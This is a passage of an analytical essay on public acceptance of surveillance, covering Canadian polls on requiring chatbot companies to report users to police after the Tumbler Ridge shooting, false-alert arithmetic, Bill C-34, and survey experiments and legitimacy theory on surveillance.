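The main survey on reporting to the police is Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026). The institute, a non-profit polling organisation, surveyed 4,005 Canadian adults from its online panel on 11–17 March, a month after the shooting. It asked whether the law should require companies like OpenAI to report users who discuss illegal or potentially illegal topics with a chatbot. The table shows the percentage who gave each answer.

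| | Yes, even if potentially illegal | Yes, if illegal | No, not at all | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32 | 45 | 9 | 15 |
| Men 18–34 | 17 | 47 | 14 | 21 |
| Men 35–54 | 21 | 46 | 19 | 14 |
| Men 55 and over | 43 | 40 | 7 | 10 |
| Women 18–34 | 25 | 51 | 5 | 19 |
| Women 35–54 | 29 | 47 | 6 | 18 |
| Women 55 and over | 46 | 41 | 2 | 11 |

Altogether, 77% wanted some legal duty to report. It is less clear what they wanted companies to report, because the question was about whether an activity is illegal, while the argument over Tumbler Ridge was about how likely and how imminent the violence was. Describing violent thoughts to a chatbot is often not a crime, so a duty to report only illegal activity might have missed the June account. A duty to report anything potentially illegal would probably have covered it, but also a great many people asking about drugs or unpaid taxes. Respondents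 may simply have meant that companies should report dangerous people.

The question also referred to "situations like this", so respondents had the shooting in mind when they answered, and availability and probability neglect may have raised support for reporting. But the shooting cannot explain the differences within the sample, because everyone was asked about the same event. Women over 55 were almost three times as likely as men under 35 to want the broadest reporting duty. Older Americans were also the most supportive of licence-plate cameras. Older people may trust the police more, or they may use chatbots less and so be less affected by monitoring.

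*Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (2026), by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, reports that 79% of Canadians were concerned about privacy and data collection. This does not necessarily contradict the previous survey, because the question was about young people's use of chatbots and the centre did not ask about reporting to the police. The centre published the results in the month of the shooting, but it questioned its 1,454 respondents before the shooting, between 28 November and 7 December 2025.

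The two results are compatible, because someone can object to a company collecting children's data for profit and still want it to call the police about a planned shooting. If concern was still 79% in March, at least 56% of Canadians (79 + 77 − 100) must have both worried about privacy and supported a duty to report.

In April, 77% of subscribers surveyed by the Canadian news site The Logic also supported a duty to report suspected imminent violence, although fewer than 1% greatly trusted technology companies with their personal information (El Shennawy, 2026, *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report*). Subscribers who choose to answer a survey do not represent Canadians as a whole, so the match with Angus Reid's 77% means little.

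Neither of the pre-attack polls, the centre's survey and a Leger poll from August 2025, can serve as a baseline. In the Leger poll, 85% wanted governments to regulate AI (CFJC Today, *Poll suggests 85% of Canadians want governments to regulate AI*, 2025), but the question was a general one about ethical and safe use.

The March survey shows that a large majority of Canadians accepted police reporting at a time when the threat was vivid and the monitoring was invisible. It cannot show whether the shooting increased support, because no earlier poll had asked about police reporting. Most Canadians may already have favoured a duty to report. The survey also cannot show whether support will last, and American concern about terrorism has risen and fallen sharply with events.

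Later polls also leave the effect of the shooting unclear. In a Leger poll from spring 2026, 69% supported age restrictions on AI chatbots. Narcity's *Most want social media, chatbot ban for kids* quotes a Leger executive who suggested the shooting and recent American court verdicts against Meta and Google as possible reasons. A pollster could still measure the effect of the shooting by mentioning it to a random half of respondents, as Pew did with terrorism in 2013.

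### Why most alerts could be wrong

Even accurate software makes many mistakes when it looks for very rare people among a very large number of users. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has one billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence. The software catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the other users.

planners caught = 1,000 × 0.9 = 900

other users flagged = 999,999,000 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 10,000

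share of alerts that are right = 900 ÷ (900 + 10,000) ≈ 8%

About eleven in twelve alerts would be about someone who is not planning violence. Catching everyone who is planning violence would raise the share of correct alerts only to 9%. Making false alerts ten times rarer instead would raise it to 47%.

About 99.5% of alerts from London's live facial recognition cameras are correct, a far higher share than in the invented chatbot example, mainly because the people being sought make up a larger share of those scanned. Roughly one face in 1,600 correctly matched someone on the watchlist, whereas only one user in a million in the example is planning violence. The cameras wrongly flag about one face in 330,000, a rate only about three times lower than the chatbot system's. An officer can also compare a face with a photograph in seconds, while staff who read a conversation have to guess what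 a stranger will do.

Human review would remove many of the false alerts, and stricter reviewers would remove more. In the table, which continues the hypothetical example, strict reviewers refer 90% of the real planners they see and 5% of the others, while lenient reviewers refer 98% and 30%.

| | Planners reported | Others reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 900 | 10,000 | 8% |
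| Strict review | 810 | 500 | 62% |
| Lenient review | 882 | 3,000 | 23% |

With lenient instead of strict review, the police would learn of 72 more planners but also receive 2,500 more reports about people who were planning nothing, or about 35 for each extra planner. Many people would accept this if it reliably stopped 72 shootings, but it would stop fewer, because some planners would never have acted and the police would not stop all the others. OpenAI made a similar choice when it loosened its criteria, though the real numbers may be very different.

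The people in the "others" column might include a novelist, a teenager making a sick joke or someone describing violent thoughts they have no wish to act on. A report to the police could bring armed officers to their door, perhaps during a mental health crisis, and leave their private conversations in a police file. It would also take up officers' time. Some of The Logic's readers doubted that the authorities had the resources to assess the conversations companies would send them.

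The chilling effect could also cause harm, because a person who fears a police visit may stop confiding in the chatbot, which then cannot suggest a crisis line or warn anyone. OpenAI cited the private nature of ChatGPT conversations as its reason for not referring users at risk of suicide or self-harm to the police.

### The dispute over a duty to report

Canadian ministers pressured OpenAI within weeks of the shooting. The Logic quotes the justice minister, Sean Fraser, warning that the government would make changes itself if they were not coming "very quickly". David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for national rules on when AI companies should contact the police.

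The best argument for a duty to alert the police is that it would add little surveillance. OpenAI already scans conversations and has staff read the worst ones, so users have lost that privacy whether or not anyone calls the police. At present the company alone decides whether to call, and in June 2025 its decision left the authorities no chance to intervene. Many American states expect therapists to act when a patient threatens someone, and a company that receives the same kind of confession could reasonably have a similar duty.

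The base rate also weakens the comparison with therapists. A therapist knows the patient and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week, while a chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users whom its staff have never met.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes mandatory reporting. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, accepts that reporting Van Rootselaar would have been better in hindsight, but argues that low reporting standards could expose users to police investigations "or worse". Since almost everything people write now passes through a technology company, a reporting duty for chatbots could spread to email, text messages and stored documents. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he says Canadians would be reluctant to have Google monitor emails and report on them.

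A defender of the duty could reply that lawmakers can limit it to chatbots, which, unlike email, respond to users and may encourage them. Geist also proposes making companies publish their rules for contacting the police and how often they do so. That would provide real figures in place of the invented ones in the hypothetical example, but it would not by itself alert the police to any dangerous user.

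Taylor Owen, a McGill University researcher, shares some of these doubts. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes want Canada to regulate chatbots immediately but caution against starting with police reporting. They think that approach raises constitutional and privacy concerns and distracts from how companies design the chatbots.

In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026), Owen interviewed Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal and opposes trading privacy for safety. Signal encrypts messages and does not collect users' data, so it has no conversations to review or report. Owen acknowledges that, as a result, Signal almost certainly carries illegal activity that nobody there knows about. Chatbot companies would find this design harder to copy, because their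 computers normally have to process a message in readable form to answer it.

### Legislation and lawsuits

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. It does not require companies to report users to the police, despite the pressure after the shooting and the 77% in the Angus Reid survey. Geist (2026), in *Everything All At Once*, sets out what the bill requires:

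- Companies must publish the criteria, "if any", that they use to decide whether to notify the police about a risk of death or serious injury, along with the number of notifications and the circumstances.
- If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, self-harm or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff.
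- A review after five years must recommend whether to make reporting to the police compulsory.

The second rule makes some monitoring compulsory, since a chatbot cannot interrupt a threat it has not detected. Software could detect threats without any employee reading the conversation. But companies that break the law face heavy fines, and an article in the Epoch Times argues that, to avoid them, companies will watch users more closely and send more conversations to the police.

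A reporting standard may also be introduced without another vote in Parliament. According to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*, the bill would let a new Digital Safety Commission issue guidance on when companies should contact the police. Department of Justice Canada's legal assessment, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection from unreasonable search and seizure among the main rights the bill affects.

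Opinions on the chatbot rules vary. rdnewsnow's *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (2026) quotes Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, who wants the government to do more about chatbots' tendency to flatter users and agree with them. By 5 December, a parliamentary committee had almost finished hearing witnesses and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The minister responsible, Marc Miller, cited Tumbler Ridge in defending the bill, but much of the argument has been about its restrictions on social media accounts for under-16s and its definition of hate speech.

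Families of the victims had filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in a federal court in California before 30 more plaintiffs, including students and staff from the school, joined them in September. Eby blamed the new cases on OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). By 18 September, the company had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the cases (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

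British Columbia then also sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities about the attacker's conversations (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Later that week, the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*). If the American court holds OpenAI liable for not reporting the conversations, AI companies will have a strong financial reason to report more users to the police, whatever the Canadian Parliament decides.

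## The cases compared, and other explanations for acceptance

After learning that OpenAI monitored conversations, most Canadians wanted a law that would make such companies report users to the police. Some Americans sawed down licence-plate cameras after learning how police used them. The table compares all five cases. The figures come from different countries, years and questions, so only large differences between the rows mean much.

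| Case | Visibility to the people watched | Recorded harm | Acceptance | When attention rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition, England and Wales | High for the van, none for database searches | A few people wrongly stopped or arrested | 64% support, 11% oppose | Support in London fell seven points in a year |
| Licence-plate cameras, United States | Cameras in plain sight, searches hidden | Over 140 examples of misuse, including stalking | 38% support, 46% oppose | Vandalism in at least 36 states, 137 local governments ended contracts |
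| State surveillance, United States and China | None for phone records, high for China's street cameras | 12 deliberate misuses confirmed at the NSA, few records in China | 48% of Americans approved in June 2013, high support in China | US approval fell to 40% by January 2014, small falls in Chinese experiments |
| Welfare-fraud algorithms, Netherlands and Australia | None | Over 400,000 unlawful debts in Australia, 43,753 recognised victims in the Netherlands (not all due to the model) | 59% of Britons worried about similar software | Dutch cabinet resigned, Robodebt ran for almost three more years |
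| Chatbot monitoring, Canada | None | Almost none from the monitoring itself | 77% wanted a legal duty to report users | Ministers demanded more reporting |

If resistance depends on how noticeable a system is and not on the harm it does, a noticeable system that has done little harm should meet more resistance than a hidden one that has done a lot. Of the ten possible pairs among the five cases, two fit this prediction. Facial recognition in England has far fewer recorded victims than the welfare schemes, but campaigners took the police to court over it. The Dutch childcare model, by contrast, ran for about five years before it got wide attention. Plate cameras have also done less recorded harm than the welfare schemes, yet they provoked vandalism across most of the United States. This pair is a doubtful fit, because the cameras stood in plain sight for years before many people objected.

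Three pairs of cases count against the claim. Police facial recognition vans, which have signs and officers, are easier to notice than plate cameras, which are unmarked boxes on poles. But Americans oppose plate cameras far more than people in England and Wales oppose facial recognition, and plate cameras have the longer record of abuse. The other two pairs compare chatbot monitoring with the NSA's phone records programme and with welfare algorithms. Chatbot monitoring is as hidden as either but has done less recorded harm. Only 9% of Canadians rejected any duty to report chatbot users, while 53% of Americans disapproved of the NSA's programme by January 2014 and 59% of Britons worried about welfare algorithms.

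The remaining five pairs don't help separate the effects of visibility and harm. Plate cameras are both more visible and more harmful than chatbot monitoring, so either could explain why people resist them more. Opposition to facial recognition and to chatbot reporting is about equal. The NSA's programme and the welfare algorithms were both hidden. The harm done by state surveillance is too poorly recorded to rank against that of plate cameras or facial recognition.

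Five chosen cases cannot establish a correlation. Someone who picked other countries, or measured resistance by lawsuits instead of polls, could reverse the score.

The least visible schemes in the table did the most harm, but this could also be because the table lists well-known systems. A surveillance system usually gets attention because people can see it or because it has done serious harm, so a list of well-known systems leaves out most of those that are both hidden and harmless. The hidden systems that remain will tend to be harmful ones, even if visibility and harm are unrelated among surveillance systems as a whole.

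### Purpose

Factorial survey experiments can separate causes that real cases mix together. They often use short written scenarios, called vignettes, and a simple model of the answers is

rating = baseline + effect of each feature + the person's general leniency + chance

Because chance decides which version each person reads, differences in average ratings show what each feature does.

Oomens, van Wegberg and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding public acceptance of data collection by intelligence services in the Netherlands*, used this method on 1,423 Dutch adults in February 2024. Each person read six scenarios in which the Dutch intelligence service AIVD collected data, and rated them from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable). The scenarios varied the threat, how long the collection lasted, whose data the service collected, the method, the type of data and whether the service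 kept all of it. The researchers used 120 of the 2,304 possible combinations. The average rating was 5.19. The table shows the largest effect of each feature, plus the effects of the other two threats.

| Change in the scenario | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|
| Disinformation campaign instead of a terrorist plot | −0.77 |
| Theft of trade secrets instead of a terrorist plot | −0.72 |
| Attack on the electricity network instead of a terrorist plot | −0.44 |
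| Thousands of Dutch residents instead of a few people outside the EU | −0.44 |
| Service keeps all the data instead of only what is useful | −0.33 |
| Hacking a device instead of getting data from a foreign service | −0.16 |
| Systematic collection instead of a single occasion | −0.08 |
| Internet traffic instead of air passenger data | −0.06 (could be chance) |

The type of threat affected acceptance most. Collecting data on thousands of Dutch residents and keeping all of it lowered the rating by 0.77 in total, the same as replacing the terrorist plot with disinformation. So a mass operation against terrorists was about as acceptable as a smaller one that targeted disinformation and kept less data. Even the least popular combination of features would score about 4.35, just above the neutral point of 4.

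One possible reason is that terrorism is more memorable. Oomens and colleagues chose threats that differed in visibility and point out that people tend to overestimate the risk of terrorist attacks. But respondents may also have had better reasons. Terrorists kill people, while stolen trade secrets mostly cost companies money, and some people may think spies who fight disinformation threaten free speech.

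British support for facial recognition also varies widely with its purpose. *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology* cites a survey in which 81–83% of Londoners supported police use of live cameras for serious crimes, 55% for minor crimes and fewer than half for nuisance behaviour. Support also varies with who runs the cameras. Another survey cited in the paper found 70% support for police use but only 7% for use in supermarkets, although a shopper could notice a supermarket's camera as easily as a police one.

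### Effectiveness

People may accept surveillance if they think it works. *Considered effective?* (Trüdinger and Ziller, 2022) tested this on 774 German internet users in May and June 2016, a few months after the Paris attacks. Each person read three scenarios about a planned terrorist attack. Half of the scenarios said surveillance was relatively certain to prevent the attack, and the other half said prevention was relatively uncertain. The scenarios also varied the terrorists' ideology, the attack's type, timing and target, and whether it would kill many people or injure several. After each scenario, respondents rated three measures from 0 to 10.

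| Monitoring of calls and online activity | Average support | Gain if surveillance would probably work |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects, with a warrant | 8.6 | 0.31 |
| Suspects, without a warrant | 5.2 | 0.64 |
| As many citizens as possible, without a warrant | 2.0 | 0.44 |

Effectiveness affected support more than any other feature of the scenarios. The prospect of many deaths instead of injuries, for example, raised support by at most 0.22. Trüdinger and Ziller describe the gains from effectiveness as standard deviations, but their tables appear to give points on the 0–10 scale. If so, the gains are 0.13 to 0.18 standard deviations, below the usual threshold for a small effect (0.2).

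Support depended much more on whom the state would watch, and whether it had a warrant, than on effectiveness. Average support was 6.6 points lower for watching as many citizens as possible than for watching suspects under a warrant, a gap ten times the largest gain from effectiveness. Respondents rated the three measures one after another, which may have led them to exaggerate the contrast, but hardly by enough to change the conclusion. Effectiveness was the strongest predictor only among the features that the researchers varied.

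Effectiveness also mattered less to people who feared more for their civil liberties when the surveillance covered as many citizens as possible. It raised acceptance by roughly 0.7 points among those with the least fear and by close to zero among those with the most, which makes sense if the most fearful think mass surveillance is wrong however well it works.

An older survey, *The citizens' perspective* (Brockdorff and Appleby-Arnold, 2015), questioned 5,361 people, nearly all of them in Europe, in the winter of 2013–14. Those who thought surveillance was effective against crime were no more likely to accept it in the places the survey listed. This does not strictly contradict the German result, because the German scenarios stated how likely a measure was to stop a particular attack, whereas the European survey measured people's general belief that surveillance works. The European sample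 was also far from typical, since 73% had a university-level education.

### Road cameras in three regions

The Dutch and German experiments asked mainly about surveillance that its targets cannot see. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Eyes on the Road*, asked about cameras in plain sight. They collected 720 responses from China, Europe and the United States, and analysed 601 after removing incomplete or hurried answers and people from elsewhere. Everyone rated three systems:

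- In the conventional system, human operators watch the footage and report accidents.
- In the AI-enhanced system, software detects accidents and traffic violations and identifies information about vehicles and pedestrians.
- In the public-shaming system, the software also recognises violators' faces and shows their photographs, names and identity numbers on a roadside screen.

The table gives average acceptance from 1 to 7, adjusted for age and gender.

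| System | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| AI-enhanced | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| AI-enhanced with public shaming | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

Adding AI lowered acceptance by 0.93 standard deviations in Europe and 1.13 in the United States, both large effects. Public shaming lowered it by a further 0.99 in Europe and 0.55 in the United States. In China, adding AI made no significant difference, and public shaming lowered acceptance by only 0.28 standard deviations.

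The conventional and AI-enhanced cameras are equally easy to see, so visibility cannot explain the gap in acceptance between them in Europe and the United States. AI may not explain all of it either, because the description of the conventional system mentioned only accidents, while the description of the AI-enhanced one also mentioned violations. Some respondents may have disliked the idea of getting caught. Europeans and Americans also thought the AI system was less capable than human operators, so doubts about its effectiveness may have contributed.

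Public shaming may be unpopular because it makes surveillance almost impossible to ignore, as the salience explanation suggests, or because the roadside screen harms people by humiliating them and publishing their identity numbers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design combined facial recognition, disclosure and public display, so it can't show which element people disliked. They also relied partly on participants to recruit others, so their samples may not represent any of the three regions.

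### Differences between countries

An older survey of internet users in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States found a similar gap between China and Western countries. Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel conducted it in August and September 2019 and reported it in *Between security and convenience* (2021). *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, gives the survey's best-known figures, which are for acceptance of facial recognition in general. *Facial Recognition* (Steinacker, Meckel and colleagues, 2020) reports the same 6,633 people's answers to a question about the technology's use "in public". The table gives percentages.

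| | China | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept facial recognition in general | 67 | 50 | 48 | 38 |
| Accept its use in public | 50 | 35 | 39 | 37 |
| Trust government institutions a lot | 61 | 10 | 10 | 23 |
| Are concerned about crime | 59 | 74 | 74 | 67 |
| Think facial recognition increases security | 62 | 64 | 62 | 54 |
| Think it increases convenience | 65 | 30 | 20 | 22 |

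Freie Universität Berlin's *The End of Anonymity?* gives 47% for general acceptance in the United States, so that figure is uncertain by a few points. The wording of the question makes a bigger difference. Asking about use in public lowered acceptance by 17 points in China and 15 in the United States but by only one in Germany, and it moved the United States from second place to last. Ranking countries by a single question about facial recognition is therefore not very reliable.

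Trust in government could explain why acceptance was highest in China, although some Chinese respondents may have been cautious about admitting distrust. Trust cannot explain the order of the other three countries, since Germans trusted their government more than Americans or Britons did but were no more accepting. Fear of crime is an even weaker explanation, because people in China were the least concerned about it. Beliefs about security were similar in all four countries, whereas far more people in China thought the technology was convenient, perhaps because many of them already used it to pay for things.

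Within each country, people who thought facial recognition threatened their privacy were less likely to accept it. But in Britain and Germany, people who thought it increased surveillance were more likely to accept it. Some of them may have regarded surveillance as a benefit, so recognizing a technology as surveillance does not necessarily turn people against it.

The survey is seven years old, and it recruited people through offers in mobile apps. Newer work has added detail but no comparable figures for acceptance. Biometric Update's *Study finds factors behind a society's acceptance of biometric surveillance* describes a study of the same four countries. Attitudes to privacy were a factor in acceptance in all four, and fear of terrorism mattered more in the United States than in some of the others. The study of road cameras suggests that the gap between China and the West persists for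 AI-enhanced systems.

### Trust, authoritarian attitudes and fear of crime

Support for facial recognition in the Home Office survey rose steeply with trust in the police. The Dutch study measured several kinds of trust separately. A one-point increase in trust in the intelligence service's competence, on a five-point scale, was associated with a rating 0.38 points higher. Trust in its integrity and in how it is supervised made no significant difference.

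The scenarios didn't specify who supervised the operation, so the results don't show that people are indifferent to supervision. Someone may also believe that the service follows the rules and still dislike them. The importance of competence is consistent with the German finding that people care whether surveillance works.

Respondents' attitudes to trust and privacy, their politics and their interest in the news together explained 13% of the variation in Dutch ratings, while the features of the scenarios explained 6.3%. So the Dutch differed more in their general attitude to surveillance than in how they responded to particular uses of it. Worry about other people's privacy lowered acceptance, but worry about one's own did not, which is consistent with the American finding that empathy for other groups predicts opposition.

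*Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts* found that people in China, Germany, Britain and the United States who lacked trust in their government were more likely to be sceptical of digital technologies in general. People with little trust may therefore object to a new camera before they know anything about it.

Some people also defer to authority more than others. Conrey and Haney (2024), in *Understanding Attitudes Toward Police Surveillance*, asked 131 American students and an online sample of 299 adults to rate ten police practices from 1 (totally unacceptable) to 5 (totally acceptable). The best predictor of acceptance was legal authoritarianism, a set of attitudes that includes trust in the police and courts and little concern for the rights of accused people. In the online sample, a one standard deviation increase in legal authoritarianism went with a 0.52 standard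 deviation increase in acceptance.

This explanation is partly circular. Someone who thinks the law protects suspects too much will naturally approve of police surveillance of suspects, so the two questionnaires may measure much the same attitude. A broader scale of right-wing authoritarianism, with questions about religion and traditional morals, did not predict acceptance once the researchers controlled for legal authoritarianism.

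Fear of crime was not a significant predictor in either sample after the researchers controlled for other factors. Conrey and Haney also cite a German study in which varying the crime rate in hypothetical scenarios made no significant difference to acceptance. This seems to conflict with the Home Office survey, in which far more people accepted live cameras in high-crime areas than in low-crime ones. But those respondents judged both kinds of area in the same survey, and many would have felt they ought to distinguish between them. A general fear of becoming a victim also differs from a response to a particular crime. Someone who rarely thinks about crime may still want the police to use every available tool after a local murder.

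### Getting used to cameras

People may accept cameras because they have lived with them for years. In Conrey and Haney's online sample, people who used more consumer surveillance technology accepted police surveillance more, with a standardised effect of 0.21. In the road-camera study, acceptance of conventional cameras was almost the same in all three regions, which Wang and colleagues attribute to long familiarity. Brockdorff and Appleby-Arnold found that CCTV was the best-known form of surveillance, known to 90% of people, and the one they were happiest with. Acceptance was 82% in city centres and 53% in high-crime areas, possibly because people were used to seeing CCTV in city centres.

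These findings suggest that people do not dislike surveillance simply because they notice it. Many people apparently prefer visible cameras to hidden ones. In the same European survey, 54% were unhappy about surveillance without people's knowledge, and 16% were happy about it.

But none of these studies followed people over time. People who like surveillance may buy doorbell cameras, so acceptance could lead to use rather than result from it. CCTV may also be popular because it reveals less about a person than a search of their bank records.

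Plate cameras show that years of exposure do not guarantee acceptance. In July 2022, before the scandals, Conrey and Haney's online sample rated them 2.95 on average, compared with 4.20 for ordinary security cameras and 3.24 for facial recognition on security footage. The sample leaned liberal, so it is not a national baseline. Still, many Americans may already have had doubts about plate cameras before the news in 2025 and 2026 turned those doubts into active opposition.

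### A rival cause or a link in the chain

Trust, purpose and effectiveness all affect acceptance, but this does not necessarily count against salience as an explanation. Each could affect acceptance regardless of how much attention people pay to surveillance, or it could be one way that attention affects acceptance.

Londoners' trust in the police could be a rival explanation for changes in acceptance, or a link between attention to facial recognition and acceptance of it. The BBC programme about Charing Cross police station lowered trust for reasons unrelated to cameras, so if support for the cameras fell as a result, trust was a rival cause. But news of Alvi Choudhury's arrest drew attention to facial recognition itself. If his arrest made readers trust the police less, and this turned them against the cameras, trust was a link. A poll taken afterwards would look the same in both cases.

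Researchers usually compare explanations by putting them all in one statistical model, but this fails if one explanation affects acceptance through another. Suppose news of an abuse causes 10% of people to stop trusting the police. If support is 73% among people who trust the police and 42% among people who do not, as in the Home Office survey, the news lowers overall support by 0.10 × 31, or about three points. An analyst who compared only people with the same level of trust would find that the news had no effect, even though it caused the whole fall.

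Two experiments could separate the possibilities. One would hold attention constant and vary a rival explanation, such as the purpose of the surveillance. The Dutch study did this. Everyone read about the surveillance with equal care, and their ratings still depended on the threat, so purpose has an effect that does not depend on attention. The other experiment would vary attention and measure a suspected link between attention and acceptance, such as trust. If reminding people of the cameras does not lower their trust, trust cannot be the link.

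The purpose of surveillance may still affect acceptance partly because some threats are easier to imagine than others. Researchers could test this by describing some disinformation campaigns in vivid detail, with named victims, and others as briefly as the Dutch study did. If vivid descriptions raised acceptance much closer to the level for terrorism, ease of imagining would explain part of the gap. If the gap stayed the same, people probably consider terrorism worse.

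Perceived effectiveness also depends on publicity. Trüdinger and Ziller note that the results of preventive measures are hard to observe. Outside an experiment, people judge effectiveness from what officials and journalists choose to tell them, such as the Home Office's count of arrests in Croydon. A government can therefore make a system seem more effective by publicising its successes, even if it works no better than before.

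Habituation is the most likely of these explanations to be a form of salience, because people stop paying attention to familiar things. But people may also learn from experience that a camera does them no harm. Reminding people of the cameras could distinguish the two, because only those who had merely stopped noticing them should object again.

### What vignettes cannot measure

Every respondent in a vignette study has just read a description of the system, so a hidden database search is as noticeable to them as a police van. Vignettes can show that the purpose of an operation affects acceptance more than its length does, but not whether purpose matters more than whether people notice the surveillance.

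In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, five times as many people had heard of police facial recognition as of welfare software. After people read a description, one and a half times as many were worried about the welfare software as about facial recognition. A vignette study would measure the difference in worry but miss the difference in awareness, which is larger and in the opposite direction.

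Ordinary polls have the same problem. Of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% used surveys and another 12.4% used survey experiments. Pollsters could reduce the problem by asking people which kinds of surveillance worry them before naming any.

A field experiment would be better. Few American plate cameras have signs, so a city could put up signs at a random half of its camera sites and compare complaints and traffic on nearby roads between the two halves. It would have to word the signs carefully, because if they said the cameras find stolen cars, any change in drivers' behaviour could be a response to the cameras' purpose rather than to their visibility.

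## What salience-driven opinion means for democratic legitimacy

A surveillance system has sociological legitimacy if people believe the authorities have a right to run it, and normative legitimacy if good enough reasons actually give them that right. A system can have one without the other. For example, people can widely support a system that ruins innocent people's lives, or stop supporting a careful, useful one because of a false rumour.

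Polls measure sociological legitimacy at best, because some people who call a system acceptable are only resigned to it and many have never thought about it. Most democratic theories also treat public agreement as part of what justifies power, so it matters whether the agreement is real.

### Consent and ignorance

The worry about hidden surveillance is a short argument:

1. Public consent helps to justify surveillance only if people know what they are consenting to.
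2. The public accepts some surveillance only because it has not noticed it.
3. So the public's acceptance does not help to justify that surveillance.

The reasoning resembles the rule for medical consent, under which a patient's signature does not authorise an operation that the surgeon never described. It removes one reason in favour of a hidden system, but the crimes the system prevents or a court's approval might still justify it. It also does not show that people would object if they knew about the system.

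People accept some surveillance systems because they have not noticed them, but they also support some that they know about. Few Britons had heard of the software that assesses welfare claims, and most were concerned about it once a survey had described it. Police searches of face databases were well known, so ignorance cannot explain the support for them.

People who have never heard of a system have neither agreed nor refused, so there is no consent for the government to cite.

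### Williams's principle

The philosopher Bernard Williams's *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) explains why some acceptance should not count even when it is sincere. Williams thought the first task of politics is to provide order and safety. A state that did this by terrorising its subjects would have replaced one danger with another. To be legitimate, a state must offer each of its subjects a justification that goes beyond the fact of its power, a requirement Williams called the basic legitimation demand.

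Williams added the critical theory principle, which holds that people's acceptance of the state's justification does not count if that acceptance was "produced by the coercive power which is supposedly being justified". Otherwise a state could make itself legitimate by indoctrination.

Among the cases here, China's social credit system most clearly shows how salience-driven opinion bears on legitimacy. The state runs the system, praises it in state media and censors its critics. Students' support fell when researchers told them how the authorities could use it for repression.

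Williams admitted that it is hard to decide what power has "produced". Officials who say nothing about a system are not indoctrinating anyone. When British police searched passport photographs without announcing it, for example, the public had no justification to accept, so the principle has no acceptance to discount. The state failed in a more basic way, by not offering the justification that Williams demanded. Many American drivers ignored licence-plate cameras because the cameras looked like boxes on poles, and coercion does not produce this kind of inattention.

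In *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, Newey writes that Williams asked whether people would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force. Researchers cannot test this on a real state, but they can give people some of the facts they lack and measure how much support remains. When Chinese internet users read about monitoring and repression, their support for cameras in public places fell only slightly, so most of it did not depend on ignorance of those particular facts. But a short message cannot undo the effects of years of state media, and some respondents may have hidden their doubts.

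Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, objects that the principle rules out too much. Some people accept the state's justification because the state's power over others has become part of their identity. The principle discounts their acceptance because state power produced it, even though the state has not coerced or dominated them. Aytac concludes that the principle really tests for circular reasoning, and that a theory of legitimacy like Williams's should discount only acceptance that results from domination, including its subtler forms.

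This objection matters for surveillance because much of the support comes from people who expect the state to watch somebody else. Aytac may be right that domination did not produce their support. But Williams required a justification for each subject, so the support of people who never claim benefits cannot show that a fraud score is justified to the people who do. This requirement seems more useful for judging surveillance than the critical theory principle, because it applies even when nobody has manipulated public opinion.

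### Delegation, secrecy and the cost of openness

One objection is that voters do not follow most of what governments do. Few people could explain how their country taxes pensions, but that does not make the tax illegitimate. Voters elect representatives to decide such things and can vote them out. If legitimacy required every citizen to know about every system, almost all government would be illegitimate.

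The objection shows that the premise about knowledge is too strong. Citizens can delegate decisions about surveillance as long as their representatives know what they are authorising and voters can find out. Several hidden systems fail even this weaker test. Police in Santa Cruz were sharing licence plate data with a national network without city officials' knowledge, and British members of Parliament protested about the passport searches only after campaigners had disclosed them. The Dutch parliament, by contrast, had openly legislated for SyRI, so civil society groups could challenge it in court.

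Some surveillance also fails if its targets know about it, as when police tap a suspect's phone. But police can keep a tap secret while making public who may authorise one, for which crimes, and how many there were last year. Most people in the ICO's survey were willing to accept this kind of secrecy about facial recognition, and they could do so because they knew the technology existed.

Risk scores are harder to disclose, since fraudsters could use a published list of risk factors to avoid detection. This is a good reason to hide factors that people can easily change, such as how they fill in a form, but not age or citizenship, which a fraudster cannot change to fool the software and which are among the factors most likely to lead to discrimination. Officials could publish those and show the rest to a judge or an auditor.

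Openness can also do harm. Stoycheff's experiment suggests that reminding people of government monitoring makes some of them less willing to speak. A system that nobody knew about would not deter lawful speech, so it might do less harm than an open one.

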